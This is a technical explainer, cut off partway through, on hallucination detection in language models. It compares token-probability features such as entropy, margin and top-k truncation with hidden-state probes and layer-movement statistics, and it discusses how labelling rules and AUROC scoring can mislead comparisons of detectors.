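# Combining token probabilities with hidden-state statistics to detect hallucinations, and whether the two signals are redundant

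## What a hallucination detector can read and how it is scored

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and sometimes it hallucinates. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as text that reads well but is factually inaccurate or lacks support in external evidence. A hallucination detector gives each answer a risk score so that a person or a larger system can check or withhold the answers most likely to be wrong. Some detectors use only the text. Others use the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it chose and to their alternatives, the internal vectors (hidden states) from which it computed those probabilities, or both.

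Newer models still guess when they could decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer among all the questions it fails to answer correctly. In September 2026, on the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) put that rate at 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On the current version, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at the start of November 2026, at 4%.

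### From hidden state to token

A language model might answer "Sydney" when a user asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. To produce an answer, the model first splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines a token's vector with information from earlier tokens, then transforms the result with a small neural network. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so a short answer produces hundreds of thousands of numbers that a detector could use.

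Suppose the model has already written "The capital of Australia is". To choose the next token, it takes the last layer's hidden state for "is", rescales it (the normalisation step) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. In Llama-3-8B that makes 128,256 rows. The product is a list of raw scores, one per token, called logits. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to one:

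$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logits are 6 for "Sydney", 5 for "Canberra" and 3 for "Melbourne", and all others are low enough to ignore. The exponentials are about 403, 148 and 20, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. A system that always picks the most probable token writes "Sydney", while one that samples tokens according to their probabilities writes "Canberra" about one time in four. The system adds the chosen token to the text, and the model repeats the procedure for the next one. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

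An output signal is anything a detector computes from these probabilities, such as the log-probability of "Sydney" (ln 0.705 ≈ −0.35) or how much more probable "Sydney" is than "Canberra". A hidden-state signal is anything the detector computes from the vectors, at any layer and for any token.

The value 0.705 is the probability of a word at one position in the text, which is only loosely related to the probability that a fact is true. A model could give "Canberra" a low probability here because "the city of Canberra" was also a likely continuation. The same model might have given "Sydney" a probability of 0.97, which would be a confident error, the kind that Alansari and Luqman say uncertainty-based methods often miss.

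### Deciding which answers are hallucinations

Scoring a detector requires a set of answers labelled right or wrong, and studies use different rules to label them. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) distinguish two criteria that go by the same name. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if any claim in it lacks support in the reference answer supplied with the question. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if a claim contradicts the reference or if a specific claim (a date, name or number) is false.

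With the reference "Canberra", both criteria accept "Canberra" and reject "Sydney". Both also reject "Canberra, founded in 1788", because 1788 is the year Sydney was founded. They disagree on "Canberra, founded in 1913". The date is correct but absent from the reference, so the faithfulness criterion counts a correct answer as a hallucination. That strictness may be what a user wants for a summary of a given document, but it is a labelling error for a trivia question.

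The easiest way to apply a rule is to measure word overlap with the reference. Many detector papers use ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. Valjakka and colleagues found a pass mark of 0.3 in one well-known detector paper and 0.5 in three others. Word overlap can mislabel answers, as the Australian example shows. Against the reference "Canberra", the correct answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.29 on the usual balanced version of ROUGE-L and fails both pass marks, because five of its six words are not in the reference. If the reference is that full sentence, the wrong answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" scores 0.83 and passes both.

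A second language model can act as judge instead. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, gives GPT-4o-mini the question, any context, the reference answers and the model's response. GPT-4o-mini then labels the response "correct", "hallucination" or "abstention", and the benchmark drops the abstentions. *CHORD* (2026), which presents a detector, uses the same three categories but groups abstentions, such as "I don't know", with correct answers. A detector scored this way can gain credit merely for recognising a refusal.

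To check how far such labels match human ones, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from the common datasets TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that need facts from more than one document) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered every question, and a human annotator labelled the 900 answers for factual correctness, using outside sources where needed. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

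ROUGE-L scored only 0.35 to 0.47 against the human labels, even after the team tuned its threshold on other answers from the same model. The best thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, about a tenth of those in the detector papers. Long answers explain part of the gap, since Mistral-7B wrote longer answers and its best threshold was the lowest.

Language-model judges did better when given the right instructions. When the prompt described the faithfulness criterion, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed with the human annotator at a kappa of 0.02 to 0.31, depending on which model had written the answers. Of Mistral-7B's 300 answers, it flagged 144 that the annotator had accepted. When the prompt described factual correctness instead, kappa rose to between 0.62 and 0.78. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 0.7 or better under both prompts, so a badly worded criterion can harm one judge much more than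 another of similar ability. When the team removed the added details from a set of answers and applied the faithfulness prompt again, the share of correct answers wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. This is good evidence that true added details caused many of the wrong flags.

### AUROC and the other scores

Most studies score detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong answers a detector catches against the share of right answers it flags by mistake, at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. The example below uses five answers and a detector whose risk score is one minus the probability of the answer.

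| Question | Answer | Label | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Turkey | Istanbul | wrong | 0.60 |
| Capital of Canada | Ottawa | right | 0.40 |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney | wrong | 0.30 |
| Capital of Japan | Tokyo | right | 0.10 |
| Capital of France | Paris | right | 0.05 |

Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. "Istanbul" outranks all three right answers, while "Sydney" outranks "Tokyo" and "Paris" but not "Ottawa". The detector therefore orders five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83 (a tie would count as half). If the model instead gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.97, its risk score would fall to 0.03, below all three right answers, and the AUROC would drop to 0.5, the value for guessing.

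AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so some studies add other measures. The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, over all levels of recall, the share of wrong answers that are flagged. For random guessing, this area equals the proportion of wrong answers in the data. Calibration error is the average gap between the risk a detector assigns and the error rate among answers given that risk. Accuracy after rejection is the share of right answers among those that remain after a system withholds the riskiest. In the table, withholding "Istanbul" raises it from three in five to three in four.

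Labelling errors affect all of these measures. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and a labeller marks a random half of the wrong ones as correct. A third of the answers labelled correct are then actually wrong. The detector can do no better than chance at separating these from the answers labelled wrong, because both are wrong. A true AUROC of 0.85 would therefore be measured as about 0.73 (2/3 × 0.85 + 1/3 × 0.5).

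Something like this seems to have happened in *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), an audit of four detectors on small Llama and Qwen models compressed to run on a user's own device. The detectors reached AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.89 on TriviaQA, but only around 0.6 on TruthfulQA with a standard labeller that matches tokens against reference answers. The audit attributes the drop to the labeller, which marked roughly half of the wrong answers as correct. Random errors at that rate would be enough to cause such a drop if most answers were wrong. For example, if two thirds were wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.65.

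Systematic label errors can raise a detector's score as well as lower it. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), random label flips understated detectors' performance, whereas labels from a language model overstated the performance of detectors that were themselves language models. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluated existing detectors, replacing ROUGE labels with those of a language-model judge that had been checked against human ratings. The AUROC of perplexity, an output signal that averages the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, fell by as much as 45.9%, for a Mistral model on the question set NQ-Open. For that model, the AUROCs under the two labelling rules had a correlation of only 0.55 across methods and datasets. A ranking of detectors under ROUGE is therefore weak evidence of their ranking under better labels.

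ROUGE-L tends to fall as answers grow longer, which matters for any comparison of output signals with hidden-state signals. A probe, a small classifier trained on the hidden states of a frozen model, can pick up traces of length and style, and these will raise its score when the labels come from ROUGE. The probe would then seem to add new information about correctness when some of that information is about the labelling rule.

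### Who can read which signals

Li and colleagues sort detectors by how much access to the model they need. Black-box detectors have only text, so they might ask the model how sure it is, or repeat a question and check whether the answer changes, say from "Sydney" to "Canberra". Grey-box detectors also have token probabilities, and white-box detectors have hidden states and other internal quantities. Their benchmark covered 16 detectors, 17 datasets and four Llama and Qwen models. Fuller access raised the best achievable performance but did not guarantee an improvement in any given setting.

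Anyone who runs an open-weight model has full access to it, as does a company with its own models. A customer using a commercial interface gets whatever the company chooses to return, which for the leading models in late 2026 is mostly text.

OpenAI's programming reference page *Create a model response* still describes an output format that lists each token's text, its log-probability and a set of top alternatives with their own log-probabilities. But in *Using GPT-6*, as it stood in late November 2026, OpenAI instructs developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". That setting is available in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. A developer who wants probabilities from this family therefore has to give up both its strongest model and the reasoning step.

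Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude. The interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty. Google has reduced access to log-probabilities. In *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced them for the chosen token and its top alternatives on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. A year later, a developer, J_Kvt, reported on Google's forum in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log-probabilities but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash did not. The reply, in August 2026, was that models in the 3 series intentionally no longer return them.

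None of these interfaces offers hidden states, so researchers outside the companies have to use open models to study combining the two signals. They mostly use models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, with between a few billion and 70 billion parameters. Only a few companies can check whether the results carry over to much larger closed models.

For those who do have full access, one objection to using both signals is that the hidden states already determine the probabilities. The model computed the probabilities of "Sydney" and "Canberra" from its last hidden state by a fixed rule, so anyone who has that vector, the normalisation and the unembedding matrix can calculate them exactly.

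## Features computed from token probabilities

A model produces a long list of probabilities for every token it writes, and nearly all of them are close to zero. Detectors reduce each list to a few numbers, then combine the numbers from all the tokens into one score for the answer.

### Measures for a single token

Let *p*(*v*) be the probability of token *v* at one position and *w* the token the model chose there. The chosen token's log-probability is ln *p*(*w*), which is 0 when the model is certain and falls as the choice becomes less likely. Its rank is one plus the number of tokens with a higher probability. The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities in the list. Entropy takes in the whole list:

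$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln p(v)$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum when all tokens are equally likely, which for Llama-3-8B is ln 128,256, or 11.8 nats. The entropy of the alternatives leaves out the chosen token and rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to one:

$$H_{\text{alt}} = -\sum_{v \neq w} q(v)\,\ln q(v), \qquad q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{1-p(w)}$$

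Suppose the model twice names "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, each time with a probability of 0.50. In case A, it gives "Canberra" 0.45 and "Melbourne" 0.05. In case B, it gives ten other cities 0.05 each.

| Measure | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "Sydney" | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Rank of "Sydney" | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.86 | 1.84 |
| Margin | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Entropy of the alternatives (nats) | 0.33 | 2.30 |

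The log-probability measures how unlikely the chosen word was, and the rank shows whether another word was more probable. Neither distinguishes case A from case B. Entropy is higher in case B, where half the probability is spread over ten cities, so a detector that relied on entropy would treat case B as riskier. A detector that relied on the margin would treat case A as riskier, because "Sydney" barely beats "Canberra" there but is ten times as likely as any rival in case B. The mathematics doesn't determine which is right, so a detector has to learn it from labelled answers. The entropy of the alternatives shows what kind of uncertainty is present. It is low when one rival holds most of the remaining probability and high when there is no clear second choice.

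A simple identity connects these measures. Writing *p* for the probability of the chosen token,

$$H = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p) + (1-p)\,H_{\text{alt}}$$

In both cases the first two terms add up to 0.69, and the last term adds half of 0.33 or half of 2.30. The entropy of the alternatives can therefore be calculated from *p* and the full entropy, so it adds no information to them. It can still be useful as a separate feature, because its weight in the full entropy shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If "Sydney" had a probability of 0.97, the full entropy would rise only from 0.13 with one alternative to 0.20 with ten equally likely ones, while the entropy of the alternatives would rise from 0 to 2.30.

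Entropy also ignores which token the model chose. If the system samples "Canberra" in case A, entropy is still 0.86, so the right answer gets the same risk score as the wrong one. The log-probability changes to −0.80, which makes the right answer look slightly riskier, and the rank changes to 2. Rank is always 1 when a system picks the most probable token, so it helps only with sampled text or text that another model wrote.

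Interfaces that return token probabilities usually return only the top few. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) proposed a detector for this setting when OpenAI's maximum was 20. The detector computes top-*k* entropy by summing −*p* ln *p* over the *k* visible tokens. Other detectors first rescale the visible probabilities to sum to one. With *k* = 3, the entropy of case B drops from 1.84 to 0.65 without rescaling and to 0.57 with it. Both values are below the 0.86 of case A, so truncation reverses the order of the cases.

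Such losses are rare on ordinary text. Across 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-24B, Moslonka and colleagues found that the median probability outside the top ten was below 0.0001. On Falcon3-10B, their detector's AUROC stopped improving once *k* reached about 8 to 10. They also note that OpenAI's interface and vLLM, a common program for running open models, typically compute the reported probabilities before applying the sampling temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. A low temperature therefore changes which tokens appear in the answer but does not shrink the entropy a detector computes at a given position.

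### From tokens to an answer

Most detectors give one score per answer, usually by a simple calculation over its tokens. *HD-NDEs* (2025) uses the mean and maximum of the tokens' negative log-probability and of their entropy as baselines. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) also includes the lowest token probability, the average margin and the probability of the whole answer.

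The mean log-probability can hide a single low-probability token. Suppose "The capital of Australia is Sydney" has six tokens, with a probability of 0.50 for "Sydney" and 0.99 for each of the others. Its mean log-probability is −0.12. An answer with six tokens at 0.88 each would have nearly the same mean, −0.13, even though none of its tokens is as improbable as "Sydney". If the first answer continued for another 54 tokens at 0.99, its mean would rise to −0.02, and "Sydney" would barely affect it.

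The lowest token probability would stay at 0.50 however long the answer became, but it has the opposite problem of making long correct answers look risky. If 2% of tokens fall below 0.2 even in correct text, and do so independently, a six-token answer has an 11% chance of containing at least one such token and a sixty-token answer has a 70% chance.

How much this matters depends on where in an answer the uncertainty appears. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied this on RAGTruth, a set of model responses based on source documents, in which annotators marked spans that the source contradicts or doesn't support. They recomputed the logits for responses from Mistral-7B and Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B, then compared the first, second and later tokens of hallucinated spans with tokens outside those spans.

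Entropy separated the first hallucinated token from the others with an AUROC close to 0.8 on all four models, but for later tokens the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. The median hallucinated span was six to eight tokens long, so entropy is little help in detecting most of a typical hallucination. This is probably because the later words follow from the first mistake. Once a model has wrongly written "Sydney", for example, it can assign high probability to the words that place the city on the coast of New South Wales.

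The figure of 0.8 may somewhat overstate how well entropy detects hallucinations. Hallucinated spans often start at the beginning of a phrase, where models tend to be less certain than in the middle. Snel and Oh checked that correct text shows no similar pattern, but they grouped its tokens by position in the response, not in the phrase. Within single responses, the AUROC for the first token also varied widely.

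Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, found the same jump on RAGTruth using a different model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, to read the text. Entropy rose from 1.18 to 1.66 at the start of a hallucinated span. The labels come in runs, with a token having a 90% chance of being hallucinated if the previous one was, and a 0.6% chance if it was not. A detector can therefore use evidence from the first token of a span to judge the tokens that follow. With 33 features per token, a network that processed the whole sequence reached an AUROC of 0.840, against 0.765 for a network of similar size that judged each token alone. However, token probabilities contributed little to that result, since features of the text itself, such as whether a word appears in the source, gave 0.832 without them.

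Even if the signal sits on one token per span, the lowest token probability may be a poor score. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) scores an answer by its least confident pair of adjacent words. Averaging the two words' confidences with a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic mean lowered the AUROC on RAGTruth by about 20 points. The geometric mean is closer to the lower value. For confidences of 0.90 and 0.02, it is 0.13, while the arithmetic mean is 0.46. Isolated improbable words are presumably common in faithful text too, so a score that is very sensitive to each of them raises many false alarms.

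### Learning the summary from data

Instead of choosing one summary, a detector can compute several and learn how to weigh them. An early example came from Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*. They ran each text through a second model, which could be smaller than the one that wrote it, and computed four features:

- the lowest token probability
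- the average token probability
- the largest gap at any position between the most probable token and the one in the text
- the smallest gap at any position between the most and the least probable token in the vocabulary

Since the least probable token has a probability of almost zero, the last feature is effectively the lowest probability the model gives its top-ranked token at any position. With probabilities from the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, a small neural network trained on these features reached 98% accuracy on the summaries in HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark. But accuracy was 99% when GPT-J was not given the document being summarised, so in that case the detector must have relied on something other than checking the summary against the document. Quevedo and colleagues suspected a pattern left by the way the benchmark's answers were generated. On another benchmark, HELM, removing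 the source text lowered performance, as expected.

Moslonka and colleagues start from top-*k* entropy averaged over the answer, which they call the entropy production rate. Their weighted version splits entropy into the contribution of each rank. If *s*<sub>*k*</sub> is the value of −*p* log *p* for the *k*-th most probable token at a position, the score is

$$\beta_0 + \sum_{k}\beta_k\,\text{mean}(s_k) + \sum_{k}\gamma_k\,\max(s_k)$$

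with the mean and maximum taken over all positions in the answer. A logistic regression learns the weights β and γ from labelled answers. In case A the second rank contributes 0.36 nats, while in case B ranks two to eleven contribute 0.15 each, so a detector with separate weights can treat the two kinds of doubt differently. The maximum keeps a brief spike from disappearing in the average.

The team tested four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on TriviaQA. A language-model judge labeled the answers and agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.90. The plain average reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81, and the weighted version reached 0.82 to 0.86. Given the same 15 probabilities per token, the method of Quevedo and colleagues scored 0.79 to 0.86. It scored slightly higher than the weighted version on Ministral-8B and lower on the other three models. At least for short trivia answers,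 four well-chosen summaries therefore capture much of the information in a more detailed breakdown by rank.

The Calibrated Entropy Score uses even fewer numbers. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) convert an answer's mean and maximum token entropy to percentiles among token entropies from correct answers. The score is the geometric mean of the two percentiles. For example, if the mean exceeds 70% of the correct-answer entropies and the maximum exceeds 98%, the score is √(0.70 × 0.98), or about 0.83.

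This formula had the best average rank of 44 variants across 80 combinations of model and dataset, which included open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters and four GPT models. Its median AUROC advantage over length-normalised entropy was only about 0.007. The reference values came from the same 500 answers as the test, so even this small gain has not been confirmed on held-out data. When Villani and colleagues replaced half of the reference tokens with tokens from hallucinated answers, the median AUROC stayed at 0.653. The percentile step seems to work mainly by putting the mean and the maximum on a common scale, since it hardly matters whether the reference answers are correct.

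### HALT and the shape of the alternatives

A detector can also keep the order of the tokens. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, treat an answer as a time series, much as one might treat a heart recording. Their main version uses probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B and works in five steps:

1. The system feeds a finished answer through Llama and records 20 log-probabilities at each token: that of the token in the text, followed by those of the 19 most probable alternatives.
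2. It computes five further features per token: the average of the 20 log-probabilities, the rank of the token in the text, the entropy of the 20 rescaled probabilities, the entropy of the alternatives, and the change since the previous token in how close the decision was.
3. A recurrent network processes the resulting 25 numbers per token in order. It carries a summary of what came before from each token to the next, and a second pass does the same from the end of the answer to the start. The output is a vector of 512 numbers for each token.
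4. The system keeps the 15% of tokens with the longest output vectors and averages them. For a 100-token answer that means 15 tokens.
5. A final layer turns the average into one score.

The detector has about 5 million parameters and does not take the words themselves as input. Shapiro and colleagues trained it on 60,000 labelled responses and tested it on about 8,100 more, covering ten kinds of task from summarisation to mathematics. They count reasoning errors as hallucinations. They took their labels from existing datasets, where people, fixed rules and GPT-4 had assigned them.

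The team compared versions of the detector to see what each part contributes. They used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for hallucinated and correct answers. The detector scored 0.616 with only the 20 raw log-probabilities and 0.670 with all five engineered features. Adding the entropy of the alternatives gave the largest gain, 2.9 points. Because the team added the features one after another and several of them overlap, a different order could have changed the gain measured for each.

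As in the example above, Shapiro and colleagues define the entropy of the alternatives by excluding the token in the text and rescaling the probabilities of the rest, which in their case are 19 tokens. They exclude the token in the text even when it was not Llama's first choice. If the text says "Canberra" in case A, the alternatives are "Sydney" and "Melbourne", and their entropy is 0.30.

The definition of the last feature is less clear. The text describes a comparison between the chosen token and its most probable alternative, and the paper's February 2026 version rescales those two probabilities before computing their entropy. That gives 0.69 in case A and 0.30 in case B. The formula in the current version uses the chosen token's share of all 20 probabilities, which gives 0.69 in both cases and so doesn't distinguish them.

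All five features are functions of log-probabilities that the network already had, so the gain of 5.4 points cannot come from new information about the answer. The features make existing information easier for a small network to learn from a limited number of examples. This complicates any test of redundancy, because a feature can raise a detector's score even if it is fully determined by the detector's other inputs.

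An analysis of which inputs most influence the output also put the entropy of the alternatives first. The log-probability of the token in the text came ninth, behind those of several low-ranked alternatives. That fits the idea that how probability is spread across the alternatives matters more than confidence in the chosen token. But the analysis multiplies each input by the output's sensitivity to it, so unless the inputs were on a common scale, low-ranked tokens would place higher simply because their log-probabilities are large negative numbers.

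The choice of pooling mattered less than the choice of features. On validation data, averaging all tokens instead of the top 15% lowered macro-F1 by 1.8 points, and taking the maximum lowered it by 2.4. Averaging any share between 5% and 50% gave a result within 0.8 points of the top 15%. As with pairs of words, averaging the most extreme values worked better than averaging all of them or using only the single most extreme one.

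The February version also compares HALT with single measures, each averaged over the answer and given one threshold for all tasks. Across the ten kinds of task, HALT had a mean macro-F1 of 0.63, against 0.41 for the entropy of the alternatives and 0.34 for perplexity. Flagging every answer would have scored 0.32. Much of the gap between HALT and the simple measures comes from using one threshold for very different tasks. On RAGTruth, the entropy of the alternatives reached an AUROC of 0.66 and HALT 0.71, and AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. The entropy of all 20 tokens scored 0.37 there, worse than guessing, because hallucinated responses tended to have lower average entropy than faithful ones.

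Llama did not write most of these answers, so its probabilities measure how likely the text is under Llama, not how sure the author was. Tokens ranked about second on average, and only 2% fell outside the top 19 alternatives, so the texts were not very unusual for Llama. The detector also learns patterns specific to one model's probabilities. Its mean AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.64 when the team applied it to probabilities from Qwen2.5-7B.

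### Doubt about wording and confident errors

Token probabilities reflect uncertainty about phrasing as well as facts. Suppose the model is about to answer the Australian question and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.50, "The" 0.45 and "It" 0.05. All three can lead to the right answer ("The capital is Canberra"), yet every measure has the same value as in case A. Moslonka and colleagues saw false alarms of this kind, especially near the start of answers. Methods that sample several answers and group them by meaning can avoid this problem, but they must generate more text.

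The opposite failure is a confident error, such as "Sydney" with a probability of 0.97. The entropy is then low, the margin is wide and the rank is 1, just as they are when the model is confident and correct. Villani and colleagues point out that if entropy has the same distribution in wrong and right answers, no test based on it can separate them. They also found their score less reliable for answers of fewer than ten tokens, and many replies to factual questions are that short.

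Quevedo and colleagues tested their four token-probability features on True-False, a dataset of short true and false statements about cities, animals, companies and similar topics. The statements come with no source text, so a detector has to rely on what the model knows. The features did worse than the dataset's published baseline with every model tested, and far worse than a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on hidden states. Quevedo and colleagues suggested adding features from the hidden layers to their own.

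## Statistics computed from hidden states

A detector can pass a whole hidden-state vector, with thousands of numbers, to a probe. Or it can reduce the vectors to a few statistics, such as how much a token's hidden state changes from layer to layer, and base its score on those.

Using the whole vector keeps all the information, but a probe then has at least one weight for every number, so it needs more labelled answers and can fit accidental patterns. It is also hard to tell from 4,096 weights why an answer looks risky. A statistic has a known meaning and needs few labels or none, but very different vectors can have the same value. Reducing the vector to statistics can still help a small classifier, as the engineered features did in HALT, because a linear probe cannot compute an angle or a distance.

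### Probes on the raw vector

The simplest probe is a logistic regression on one hidden state *h*:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

The product *w* · *h* multiplies each number in the vector by its weight and adds the results. Whoever builds the probe has to choose which layers and tokens to use and, if there are several of either, how to pool them.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced SAPLMA, an early probe of this kind. They built the True-False dataset for it, mostly by filling templates with entries from tables ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", with 34 in a false version). The dataset has 6,084 sentences on six topics. They ran each sentence through a language model and trained a small neural network, with about 1.1 million parameters, to classify the sentence as true or false from the hidden state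 of its final word. They always tested the network on a topic excluded from its training data.

With the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT, a probe on layer 20 of 32 had the best average accuracy, 71%, against 64% for the last layer. With Llama-2-7B, layer 16 reached 83% and the last layer 71%. Azaria and Mitchell had expected middle layers to do better, since early layers deal with low-level features of the input and the last layer with choosing the next token. But when they tested the OPT probe on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself, layer 28 had the highest AUROC, 0.76, against 0.72 for layer 20, and they could not explain why. They also considered giving the probe the token probabilities, but suspected that these might be redundant, especially if the probe had hidden states from every word.

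Most of the effort in building such a probe goes into labelling its training data. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection*, produced the labels automatically for their detector, MIND. They cut a Wikipedia article off just before a randomly chosen name and let the model continue. If the continuation began with the right name, they labelled it correct, and if the name did not appear at all, they labelled it a hallucination. This method can mislabel true continuations. For example, if the article says that Parliament House is in Canberra and the model writes "the Australian Capital Territory", the continuation is labelled a hallucination even though it is true.

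To choose an input for MIND, Su and colleagues compared layers and pooling methods on 5,000 continuations from Llama-2-13B-Chat. Accuracy was 71.2% with the last token in the last layer, 69.9% with the average over all tokens in that layer, and 70.5% with the average over all tokens and layers. These gaps are not much larger than sampling error. Only the first layer was clearly worse, at 65.3%. They chose the last token of the last layer. The last token is a natural choice because only its vector can draw on the whole answer.

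Mrykhin and Malykh's *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) changes the hidden states as well as the classifier. It inserts a few trainable vectors among the input token vectors, runs the model with its weights frozen, and applies a linear probe to one of the resulting hidden states. Training adjusts the inserted vectors and the probe together, so the vectors act as a learned instruction to bring out information that helps predict errors. For Qwen3-8B with five inserted vectors, there are about 25,000 trainable parameters.

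On TriviaQA, this raised the AUROC from 0.762 to 0.856 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.755 to 0.868 for Qwen3-32B. It beat an ordinary linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) on medical questions, where both probes performed close to chance. This probe needs another pass through the model, while an ordinary probe can reuse hidden states the model has already computed. Neither kind generalized well to new data. With Gemma-3-12B, probes of both kinds trained on two datasets had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.63 on a third.

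The best layer again varied with the model and the task. For measurements taken after the answer, the median best layer was 19 of 28 for the smallest Qwen3 model, 25 of 36 for the 8B and 57 of 64 for the 32B. It was 15 layers from the end on TriviaQA but three from the end on the medical questions. A developer therefore has to choose the layer on validation data for each model and task.

Mrykhin and Malykh also placed their probe at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything. In eight of the nine combinations, it still beat the ordinary probe that had access to the answer. At that position, a probe can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question wrong, so if the model samples "Sydney" once and "Canberra" once, both answers receive the same score.

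### Distance between successive layers

Instead of learning from the vector itself, a detector can measure how much it changes on the way through the model. Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *HalluShift*, a detector that also uses token probabilities, start from the idea that this movement differs between true and false answers. One of their measures is cosine similarity. For a token's hidden states *a* and *b* at two layers,

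$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

where ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and a token's vector moved from (3, 4) at layer 10 to (4, 3) at layer 12. Both vectors have length 5 and their product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. If the vector had moved to (−4, 3), the cosine would be 0, a right-angled turn. If it had moved to (6, 8), the cosine would be 1 even though the vector had doubled in length, because cosine similarity only measures direction.

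The second measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. Hidden states are not probabilities, so Dasgupta and colleagues first apply a softmax to each vector. The resulting entries correspond to positions in the hidden state, not to words, so they are unrelated to the next-token probabilities. The softmax also gives great weight to the largest values. If one number in a vector of 4,096 is 10 and the rest are 0, it receives 84% of the total.

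The formula does not specify how to measure the distance between two positions, whose numbering is arbitrary. Comparing the two sets of values without regard to position avoids this problem, but it gives the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) a distance of zero, although their cosine similarity is only 0.8.

Dasgupta and colleagues compare layers two apart and average each measure over the answer's tokens. On TruthfulQA with Llama-2-7B, a classifier using only the Wasserstein distances reached an AUROC of 0.815, one using only the cosines 0.809, and one using both 0.846. These features also include the same measures for attention, the weights with which a layer mixes in information from other tokens, so hidden states alone might have scored lower. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) applied the same measures to six models in Arabic and English. They found that the measures computed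 from hidden states were more informative than those from attention in most settings.

It is risky to assume that more movement between layers always means a higher, or always a lower, risk of error. In *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined Chain-of-Embeddings, an earlier method that uses a fixed formula to combine the length and angle of the steps between layers into a score. How right and wrong answers compared on these two features varied by model. A logistic regression trained on the same features with labeled answers had a consistently higher AUROC than Chain-of-Embeddings.

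### Dispersion across layers

Srey and colleagues' own detector, SIVR, uses a looser assumption, that errors show up in how widely a token's hidden states are spread across the layers. It computes two measures of spread for each token *t*:

$$v_t=\log\det(\Sigma_t+\alpha I)=\sum_i\log\lambda_i$$

$$c_t=1-\left\lVert\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\frac{h_t^{l}}{\lVert h_t^{l}\rVert}\right\rVert$$

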